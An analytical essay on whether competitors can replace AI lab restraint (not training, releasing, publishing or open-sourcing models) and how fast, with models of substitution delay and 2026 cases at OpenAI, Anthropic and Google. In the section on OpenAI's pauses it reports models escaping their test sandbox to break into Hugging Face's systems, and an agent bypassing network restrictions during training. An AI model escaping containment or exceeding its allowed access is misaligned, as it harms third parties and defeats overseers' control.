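# Which kinds of AI lab restraint competitors can replace, and how fast

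## The four kinds of restraint and what replacing one means

A few companies, known as AI labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the West; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are among the strongest in China. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any lab has reached by a given date, whether or not the lab has released the model.

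Restraint is a lab's choice not to do something with AI that it could do and would otherwise have done. It takes four forms: a lab can decline to train a larger model, to release a model it has finished, to publish the methods behind it, or to give out the model itself for others to run. A lab that cannot get the chips for a larger training run is not restraining itself, and neither is a lab that shelves a model because nobody would pay for it.

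The usual objection to proposals for restraint, that a competitor will do the thing instead, is true or false depending on what the lab withholds and who is waiting for it. A rival with its own data centres can train its own large model, but a hospital's security team can't and has to wait until somebody offers it one.

### How a model comes about and spreads

Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train small models, vary the design, the data or the training procedure, and keep the changes that still seem to help as models grow. These experiments use compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models.

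Next, the lab pretrains a large neural network by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, adjusting its weights to improve the predictions. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. A pretraining run at the frontier uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in programming, mathematics or other work, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Progress increasingly comes from this and other refinements after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the yearly scientific report on AI risks. A lab that promises not to train a larger model can still improve its models this way.

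The lab also tests the model and builds safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now layer these safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. This work can take months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4.

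Staff often use the model well before its public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the practice, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Developers increasingly rely on such models for engineering and AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a model can be used inside a lab without ever being released. A later revision adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were apparently used internally before their release.

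Public access usually starts with a hosted service. The model stays on computers the lab controls or rents, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The lab can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Some models go only to approved organisations at first. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos among the cases from the first five months of 2026. A lab may also sell a weaker version of the model it has. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected labs to train a large base model, keep it back, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell.

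Knowledge of how the lab made the model and a copy of the model's weights can also leave the lab. The lab may publish that knowledge in a paper or technical report before it releases the model, long afterwards, or never. A model has open weights when anyone may download them, and nobody can recall them once they are published. A lab may publish the weights after it announces the model or offers it as a service. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

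### What each restraint withholds

Declining to train a larger model is the only one of the four restraints that withholds the capability from the lab itself as well as from everyone else. The lab's researchers have no new model to work with, customers have none to buy, and rivals have none to steal or copy.

Declining to release a finished model is different because the lab's staff can still use the model, including to build the next one. Outsiders lose the service and what they could have learned from its answers, above all through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

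When a lab stops publishing its methods, customers can still use its product. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two examples of methods kept secret. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason in writing before they answer. Stopping publication prevents only one form of what the field calls spillover. Knowledge also spreads through staff who change jobs, through suppliers, and through what people can infer from the product itself.

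When a lab withholds a model's weights, outsiders can use the model as a service but don't get a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the advantages of having a copy: the holder can run the model privately, adapt it, study its internals, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. A lab that keeps the weights can detect misuse, repair safeguards, choose its users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these abilities if it publishes the weights.

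### Substitutes and the two delays

A substitute is a model, method or set of weights from another source that is good enough for the purpose the withheld one would have served. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical treatment of decisions about open weights, Commey (2026) ties an adequate substitute to a specified capability and points out that a model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a break-in unaided. One withheld model can therefore have several substitutes that become available on different dates.

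Replacement time runs from the date the withheld thing would have been available to the date a substitute is available to a given actor. It depends on both the thing and the actor, so a model's replacement time is defined only for a specified actor. It can be zero if an equivalent is already on the market.

Replacement time then feeds into two kinds of delay:

- Frontier delay is how much later anyone at all first reaches a given capability because of the restraint.
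- Diffusion delay is how much later that capability reaches other labs, users or the public because of the restraint.

Both compare the world with one in which the lab went ahead. Suppose a lab skips a training run and a rival reaches the same capability two months after the lab would have. The frontier delay is two months, even if the lab abstains for a decade. If the rival was going to get there first anyway, the frontier delay is zero and the lab has given up only its own position. If the lab relents before any substitute appears, its own release ends the delay.

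Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows a diffusion delay with no frontier delay. Anthropic's employees could use the model from 24 February 2026, and on 7 April the company announced it and released it only to selected partners. Withholding it from the public did not delay the frontier, because Anthropic already had the capability. The public waited until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many separate tests, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates 161 for Mythos Preview and gives 160 for Fable 5. These scores are close enough to treat the launch of Fable 5 as the end of the delay for general purposes. The delay was 105 days if Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos Preview to the public when its employees got access, or 63 days if it would have done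 so on the day of the announcement.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures notes blog, treats this pattern as a danger in itself. A lab that keeps a model in-house can use it to develop a stronger one, which widens the gap between what exists and what the rest of society has seen and can prepare for. The post tentatively advises delaying public release only where the lab also slows development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably lowers the risk of misuse in the short run, and that release would give other labs a research tool and outputs to distill. That last point complicates the example of Mythos. If withholding a model slows a rival that would later have taken the lead, the diffusion delay eventually becomes a frontier delay.

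### Peers, followers and users

One kind of competitor that might need a substitute is a peer, a lab with computing power and staff comparable to those of the lab that holds back, as OpenAI is to Anthropic. A peer probably already has a similar model on the way. It mostly needs information from its competitors, and it has other sources even for that. Buck reports that some labs are good at tracking rumours about their rivals.

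A follower has about a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power or less, and trails by months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5 (a figure it marks as speculative) and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about eleven times fewer, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores 148 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150. Training compute for one model is a rough guide to a lab's resources, but the comparison shows that followers can get close to the frontier of a few months earlier with a fraction of the compute. Part of the reason may be that they can learn from other labs' papers, open weights and model outputs. Followers need their own category because a restraint that barely affects a peer may take away the work a follower depends on.

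Users, who include nearly all companies, hospitals and public agencies as well as private individuals, cannot build models themselves. An equivalent model inside another lab is no use to them until that lab releases it in their country at a price they can afford. Users can also lose access to a hosted model. According to GovAI, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and the version of Mythos it had offered to approved users. Open weights protect against that only for users who can run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the costly chips that AI runs on, for Kimi K3, so most users would need a company to host it for them.

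The table sets out where each group would look.

| The lab does not… | A peer | A follower | A user |
|---|---|---|---|
| train a larger model | trains its own | has no stronger model to learn from until some other lab trains one | waits for another lab to train and release one |
| release a finished model | uses or releases its own equivalent | loses outputs it could have trained on | waits for another lab's release |
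| publish its methods | rediscovers them, or picks them up through staff and rumour | loses a shortcut and turns to other labs' papers | feels it only indirectly, through slower or dearer products |
| release the weights | seldom needs them | loses a ready-made base to build on | keeps hosted access where the lab offers it, and loses private use |

### Several channels at once

Most actors have more than one way to get a substitute. Commey's list includes independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by foreign labs or competitors. An actor needs only one of these to work, so it waits only until the fastest one provides a substitute.

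Suppose each channel has a constant rate, written λ: the chance per month that it delivers, given that it has not done so yet. A channel with rate λ takes 1/λ months on average, and the chance that it has still delivered nothing after *t* months is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the channels are independent, the chance that all of them have failed so far is the product of the separate chances, $e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots)t}$. That expression has the same form as before, with the rates added up. Hence

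$$\text{expected wait} = \frac{1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\dots}$$

Suppose an actor could build a substitute in 12 months on average, imitate the withheld model in 12, or wait for another lab's release, which takes 6. These numbers are invented. The monthly rates are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6, which sum to 1/3, so the expected wait is 3 months, half of what the fastest channel would take alone. If the lab shuts off imitation completely, the remaining rates sum to 1/4, and the expected wait rises by only one month, to 4 months.

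Closing the same kind of channel can add far more delay in other cases. For example, a follower might need 24 months to develop the capability itself and 6 to imitate it, with no other release expected. Its expected wait is 4.8 months if it can imitate and 24 if it can't. The delay a restraint adds depends on which channels it leaves open, so "someone else will do it" can be a sound reply about one actor and a poor one about another.

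The formula depends on assumptions, which Commey acknowledges. The first to fail is that the channels are independent. A new export control on chips could slow both a lab's own development and its competitors' releases, and a published breakthrough could speed up everything. When channels speed up or slow down together, having several of them shortens the wait less. In the example, if all three always ran early or late in the same proportion, another lab's release would always come first and the expected wait would be 6 months instead of 3. One channel can also depend on another. If the other lab was itself relying on imitation, shutting imitation off might delay its release from 6 months to 12. The actor's expected wait would then rise from 3 months to 6, but applying the formula without accounting for that delay would give only 4.

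Constant rates are just as doubtful. They imply that an actor who has worked for ten months is no nearer to success than on the first day, whereas real training runs progress toward completion. If every channel in the example took exactly its average time, the wait would be 6 months, and closing imitation would change nothing. The 3-month figure therefore depends heavily on the chance that a project averaging twelve months finishes much sooner, even within a week. The restraint itself may also change the rates. In Commey's model, an actor puts more effort into finding a substitute when access is worth more to it, but each actor chooses its effort separately and does not compete for scarce chips or staff.

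Access can be partial, contrary to the assumption that it is all or nothing, because a model can be a substitute for some tasks and not others. Kimi K3 came first in a public comparison of web-page building, ahead of every American model, but preliminary results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In July 2026, then, web designers had a substitute but mathematicians did not. Having a model's weights also doesn't guarantee being able to run them, and Commey accounts for this with an extension that adds a delay between the release of weights and when a particular actor can run them.

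Nobody has good values for the rates. Commey's are illustrative, and Commey notes that the time different actors need to find an adequate substitute has not been measured. The formula is useful for seeing which channel matters but much less useful for predicting a date. Commey's broader use of it, to study whether attackers or defenders wait longer when weights are withheld, rests on the same assumptions.

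### Two ways to measure a lag

Nobody can observe the rates, so most estimates of replacement time start from lags. A lag is how many months later one lab or group reaches a capability than another, and there are two ways to count it.

The backward-looking measure is how long ago the frontier was at the level of the follower's best model today. The forward-looking measure is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but they differ when the leader jumps ahead. Suppose both gain one point a month and the follower is six points behind, so each measure gives six months. If the leader then gains six points overnight, the forward-looking lag rises to twelve months, while the backward-looking lag stays at six because the date when the frontier passed the follower's level hasn't changed.

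Something close to this happened with Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds that it has a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The paper also finds a forward-looking lag of about 11 months behind Mythos Preview, based on the trend for Chinese models as a whole. Mythos Preview doesn't affect the backward-looking lag because Kimi K3 scores far below it.

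Replacement time is how long others will take to match a model that a lab withholds today. Writers usually quote a different lag, the time since the lab passed the others' present level, because replacement time can only be forecast until the others catch up. The backward-looking lag is little help in making that forecast. In past cases, we can measure how long catching up took. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, finds that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Even this kind of lag should be applied to restraint with care, because GPT-4o was on public sale during those seven months and anyone could study its answers, which would not have been possible if OpenAI had kept the model private.

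The measured lag also depends on the method. Labs release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. Analysts can date the lag from the older model, the newer one, or a smooth line through all of them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly above that of the model it was catching up to, the same data gave six months. The choice of tests can matter even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while the results DeepSeek picked for its own report made the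 model look about two months behind.

The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Buck notes that two months of advance information would be worth far more when AI is speeding up AI research than it is now. A two-month lag would likewise matter far more then.

All of these measurements date models by their public release, and a lab that practises restraint breaks the link between release and capability. Let the leader hold a finished model for $h_L$ months before releasing it, and let the follower hold its equivalent for $h_F$ months. Then

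$$\text{true lag} = \text{lag between releases} + h_L - h_F$$

If a follower releases its model five months after the leader, but the leader had held its model for three months and the follower for one, the true lag is seven months. The correction has been large in the past. Buck recalls that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten. Buck thinks competition has since pushed labs to release models soon after they finish training and testing them, so the error from using release dates should usually be smaller today.

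The error is largest when a lab withholds its best model, because the comparison then leaves that model out. CAISI compares only publicly released models, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap because leading labs do not always release their most capable systems. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on Kimi K3's ranking against publicly available models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that part of the apparent catch-up came from American labs holding back stronger models. This is plausible, but outsiders could not check it at the time. Public comparisons may miss more of the best models in the future. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth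 expected public release.

It would be better to date models by their first internal use, but most of those dates are unavailable. Doing so would move Mythos Preview six weeks earlier, from April to February. The essay on Chinese models still uses the April date, because the February version may not have been the same model and the other models' internal dates are unknown. Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: announcement, hosted access, publication of the weights, and the day a given actor can run it. Studying restraint requires a fifth, the day the lab's own staff began using the model, but developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally.

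## Not training a larger model

The claim that a competitor will train the withheld model anyway rests on four premises:

1. Another lab has enough compute for the training run.
2. It knows how to turn that compute into an equally capable model.
3. It wants to.
4. Its progress does not depend on the lab that stops.

Even if all four premises are true, the competitor needs time to train the larger model, and the restraint delays the frontier until it does. A few peers come close to meeting every premise. Followers don't have the compute today, and they learn a good deal from the labs ahead of them, so a halt by the leading labs slows them too.

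### Which peers could step in

Very few companies can afford to train a cutting-edge model. Second Thoughts' May essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes such a model as a multi-billion-dollar project and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, to train GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

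Money and chips don't guarantee a good model. According to the essay, three of the five companies, Meta, xAI and Google, were getting poor results for what they spent. xAI had built two gigantic data centres in record time and was handing one to Anthropic because it couldn't make use of it. On this view, only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly had both the compute and the skill to compete with each other. The judgement of Google was out of date by November, when Google had a model close to the best. A company that already has the chips and the researchers can evidently catch up again within half a year.

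A peer's willingness to replace the missing model matters less when the pause is short, because the peer's next run is usually planned or already under way and it only has to carry on as before. This doesn't hold if the peer stops too. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards. However, OpenAI's own pauses ended before Anthropic's began.

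Peers also depend on each other to some extent. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, and some Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if Google made them switch from Anthropic's Claude to its own tools. If a lab skips its next training run, its peers still know about the reasoning breakthrough and can still buy the current Claude. They lose only the next breakthrough and the next tool, which is a small loss over six weeks but could be a large one over several years.

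### The limit on what one lab can delay

For a short pause, then, it is reasonable to treat a peer as independent, and the delay follows from two numbers. Suppose the leader would have reached some capability at date *T*, and the runner-up would reach it *L* months later. The leader now pauses for *P* months before getting there, and everything it does afterwards comes *P* months later than planned. It reaches the capability at *T* + *P*, and the runner-up reaches it at *T* + *L*. Whichever lab is first sets the frontier, so

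$$\text{frontier delay} = \min(T+P,\;T+L) - T = \min(P, L)$$

If the leading lab pauses for six weeks and the runner-up is two months behind, the capability arrives six weeks late, and the leader is still first by a little under three weeks. If the runner-up is two weeks behind, the capability arrives only two weeks late, because the runner-up gets there first and the other four weeks of the pause add no delay.

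The formula also implies that a lab acting alone can't delay the frontier by more than its lead, however long or often it pauses, as long as its rivals are independent. If the lead is two months, a first pause of six weeks delays the frontier by six weeks, a second adds less than three weeks, and a third adds nothing because the lead is gone.

When several labs pause together, *L* becomes the lag of the nearest lab that doesn't join. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By those figures, one American lab pausing alone can delay larger models by at most a few months. All the American labs together could delay them by six to twelve months, or longer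 if Chinese labs depend on the American ones.

The true delay can be shorter than min(*P*, *L*) if the leader makes up some of the lost time or the runner-up speeds up once it sees an opening. The delay can exceed *L* if the runner-up was relying on the leader, but it can't exceed *P* once the leader resumes and keeps to its shifted schedule. *L* has to be the true lag, not the lag between releases.

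The formula measures the delay in months, but the amount of progress made in a month is growing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. If that is right, a six-week pause at Anthropic in late 2026 holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have in late 2025.

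### Whether a follower can make up for missing compute

A follower can't simply carry out the training run that the leader skipped. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). The essay examines whether a lab with a tenth of the compute could use it efficiently enough to compete at the frontier anyway.

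A lab with less compute could try to make up for it with better ideas, but Epoch AI concludes that such labs probably don't innovate faster, and may well innovate more slowly. Scarcity pushes labs to economise, and DeepSeek has found several influential ways to save compute. Frontier labs may also hesitate to risk a very large training run on an untested method. But AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, partly to find out whether a method still works at scale. Some of the best methods, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, also save more compute in larger runs. Richer labs can pay more for talent too. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

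Copying a method is quicker than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, within seven months of its release, and some of the labs that followed OpenAI's o1 used several times less training compute than OpenAI did. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to run its own training. Epoch AI assumes this would take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Leaders also learn from everyone else by reading their papers and hiring their staff. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace research.

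Epoch AI finds a third method, distillation, more promising, but guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. It thinks labs with little compute probably can't compete at the frontier. This view is tentative, because the evidence is thin and another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn it.

The compute gap is a good reason to think a follower can't keep up with a frontier that keeps moving. It is a weaker reason to think a follower can't catch a leader that stops, because the target is then fixed. Followers have often reached the frontier of a few months earlier with far less compute, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. They also add chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match what the leader has today in about 20 months if its compute doubled every six months, even without new ideas. Export controls and weak domestic chip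 production may keep Chinese labs below that rate, though smuggled chips and chips rented abroad help them. The compute gap therefore makes replacement slow, perhaps very slow, but doesn't rule it out.

### When the follower depends on the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of agreements to pause AI, puts the follower's dependence into one equation. Let *F* be the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> the follower's. With constant speeds, which simplify Gan's version, the follower advances at the rate

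$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower has more to learn when the gap is wider.

In this illustration with invented numbers, capability is measured in units of the leader's monthly gain, so the leader's speed is 1. The follower's own research runs at 0.5, and *δ* is 0.08. The gap is steady when the follower moves as fast as the leader, so learning has to supply the missing 0.5. That happens when 0.08 times the gap equals 0.5, at a gap of 6.25. An observer would see the follower advancing at the leader's speed, always 6.25 months behind.

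Now the leader stops. If the follower were independent, it would keep its speed of 1 and draw level after 6.25 months. Instead it slows down as it approaches, because there is less and less left to learn. If *G*<sub>0</sub> is the gap when the leader stops, the time to draw level is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right) = \frac{1}{0.08}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{0.5}{0.5}\right) \approx 8.7 \text{ months}$$

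From then on the follower has nobody to learn from and advances at 0.5, half its former pace. This slowdown matters more than the extra two and a half months because, if the leader never resumes, every further step takes the follower twice as long as it would have taken the leader. The more advanced the capability, the longer the delay.

| When the leader would have reached the capability | Delay if the rival is independent | Delay if the follower depends on the leader |
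|---|---|---|
| at the moment it stops | 6.25 months | 8.7 months |
| 3 months later | 6.25 months | 11.7 months |
| 6 months later | 6.25 months | 14.7 months |
| 12 months later | 6.25 months | 20.7 months |

Saying that competitors would "catch up in six months" can describe their lag fairly and still badly underestimate the effect of a halt. thezvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, similarly doubts that China would push the frontier far if American labs held back.

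A leader that pauses temporarily permanently loses part of its lead over an independent peer, but gradually regains its lead over a dependent follower. In the example, a six-week pause cuts the gap from 6.25 to about 4.9. When the leader resumes, the follower has less to learn from it than before, so the follower progresses more slowly than the leader and the gap widens again towards 6.25. Half of the lost lead returns in 8.7 months. A leader whose only rivals are dependent followers can therefore pause more than once without permanently using up its lead.

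Gan's fuller version lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. In its main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts. Gan chose those two figures to fit estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then inferred from them how much the follower depends on the leader, so the inference shouldn't count as separate evidence of dependence. Nobody has measured *a* or *δ*, or shown that followers learn a constant share of the gap.

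Two variations in the paper are still useful. In the first, the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, which is less than the original lag because its research accelerates on the way. So even for a peer with ample compute, the lag can overstate how long it needs to catch up. In the second, both sides pause and the follower later resumes in secret. Because it keeps adding chips during the pause, it needs 8.6 months to reach the level where the leader stopped if it resumes after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. A halt on training therefore gives less protection the longer it lasts, if the data centres keep growing.

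### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few people who want American labs to slow down propose that they stop completely. In the constant-speed version of Gan's equation, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research never falls behind. If the leader in the example slows from a speed of 1 to 0.75, the gap shrinks towards 3.1. At 0.5 the gap shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and below 0.5 the follower eventually passes. In Gan's main scenario, the leader needs to spend only about 0.9 per cent of its compute on capability research to stay in front, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. That figure seems far too optimistic to plan around, because it depends on an inference that the follower's own research is weak.

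A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, supports a milder version of the same conclusion with a different argument. In one of its scenarios, the United States limits either labs' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. According to the analysis, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it.

The argument about compute is that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so labs that give up a large share of their compute lose less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, American labs that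 gave up half their compute would lose a little over three months. A cap that stopped their compute from growing would set them back more, because their lead would keep shrinking for as long as Chinese labs kept adding chips.

The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate, but METR's finding suggests a rough scale. If AI accounts for the whole doubling of Anthropic's pace, a ban on using it in research would return the company to about half its current speed. In the example above, a company moving at exactly half speed keeps its lead, though the lead dwindles. But the example's numbers are invented, and Chinese labs could go on automating their own research, which would raise *a*. ChinaTalk's confidence seems better founded for a limit on compute than for a long ban on automation.

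As long as American labs keep their lead, they set the frontier, so their slowdown delays the frontier by the same amount. The delay becomes shorter than the slowdown only once someone else passes them.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how partial a halt in training can be. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned frontier run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products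 also continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September.

The two-week pause could have delayed the frontier by at most two weeks, and by that much only if OpenAI was at least two weeks ahead of everyone else in the capabilities those models would have had. The hold on the largest run may have mattered more, but OpenAI didn't say in its two posts when that run had been due to start or how far along it was, so outsiders can't tell how long the hold was.

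OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covers, and says that the stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Because these safeguards slow every later run, they may end up causing more delay than a pause, which shifts the schedule only once.

The second halt was broader and shorter. During a training run without internet access, an agent bypassed the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* dates this to 20 September and quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Reuters's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Singh) dates the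 incident to 2 September. The two accounts agree more closely on the pause. OpenAI announced it in late September and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, so it lasted at most a week and a half. Since then, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company has trained its frontier models without internet access.

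The August pause covered reinforcement learning. The wording of the September pause is ambiguous, and on one reading it covers only work in which models use tools, not pretraining. If so, OpenAI could have kept preparing or even pretraining a larger model throughout. By late November, thezvi's *AI #196* notes, the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so the pauses did not stop it from producing new models. The pauses may still have delayed these models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows when they would otherwise have come out.

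### Anthropic's delay, and how much time a lab recovers

Anthropic's case fits the definition of training restraint more closely. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. No incident prompted the decision. The company wanted to protect the weights better against theft and to improve alignment, the fit between the model's behaviour and human intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others.

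Anthropic continued much of its other work. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same month the larger run had been due to begin. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research also went on. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he expects this to offset some of the delay but by no means all of it.

A lab can recover lost time by continuing its research during the six weeks. Researchers running small experiments may find a better training method, and the run will then produce a stronger model than it would have if started in November. They can also keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning, which may give those models some of the new model's capabilities without any delay.

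New chips also make up some of the delay. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not a lab is training. At that rate, a lab has about 17 per cent more compute after six weeks. If a three-month run could use all of the extra chips, it would finish roughly two weeks sooner and make up a third of the six-week delay. This rough calculation ignores chips that arrive during the run and chips that the lab has already promised to customers.

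Recovery will also be harder because more than a hundred people who might have been improving the training method, including some senior technical leaders, are doing something else. If they stay in those roles after January, the company's research will be slower than it would have been, and the lost time will keep growing after the pause ends. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei's estimate of "by no means all" is plausible, but he is an interested party and gives no number in either account.

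If the lab recovers *R* months of a pause of *P* months, the frontier delay becomes min(*P* − *R*, *L*). With the two-week recovery calculated above, Anthropic's six-week pause would delay the frontier by four weeks if its nearest rival were two months behind. If the rival were two weeks behind, the delay would still be two weeks, and the recovery would only help Anthropic regain its lead.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more basic question of whether outsiders can know that there was a delay at all. Nobody outside the company saw the original date in November, nobody will see the actual start, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. This is a fair complaint about the dates but a weaker one about the delay itself, which Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it said that it had put off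 pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and the post itself concedes that something probably did move.

### What Google's releases show

Google released several new models while its two rivals were holding back, which at first looks like replacement. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and made it generally available on 13 October. Gemini 4 Neon followed in November and was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

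Google must have started work on Argon and Neon before it could have known about the pauses it seems to be exploiting. It announced Argon six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its August pause, which is hardly enough time to decide on a new flagship, pretrain it, refine it with reinforcement learning and test it. If anything, Argon was late. Google had planned to release another model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June and then dropped it, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Neon appeared less than a month after Anthropic's prospectus and before Amodei's announcement.

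The releases are still useful evidence about *L*. A Google spokesperson called Argon comparable to Astra and to Anthropic's Opus on key coding and cyber benchmarks, although by Google's own figures it trailed on two of the four coding tests in the announcement. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Neon came third overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, just behind larger and slower models. So by November Google was close behind the best public models. If one of the other two leading labs stopped for a long time, two peers could now take its place. Adding a third competitor can't raise *L*, because the formula uses only the nearest rival.

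How near Google is to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released is another matter, and the index can't show it.

### What nobody can observe yet

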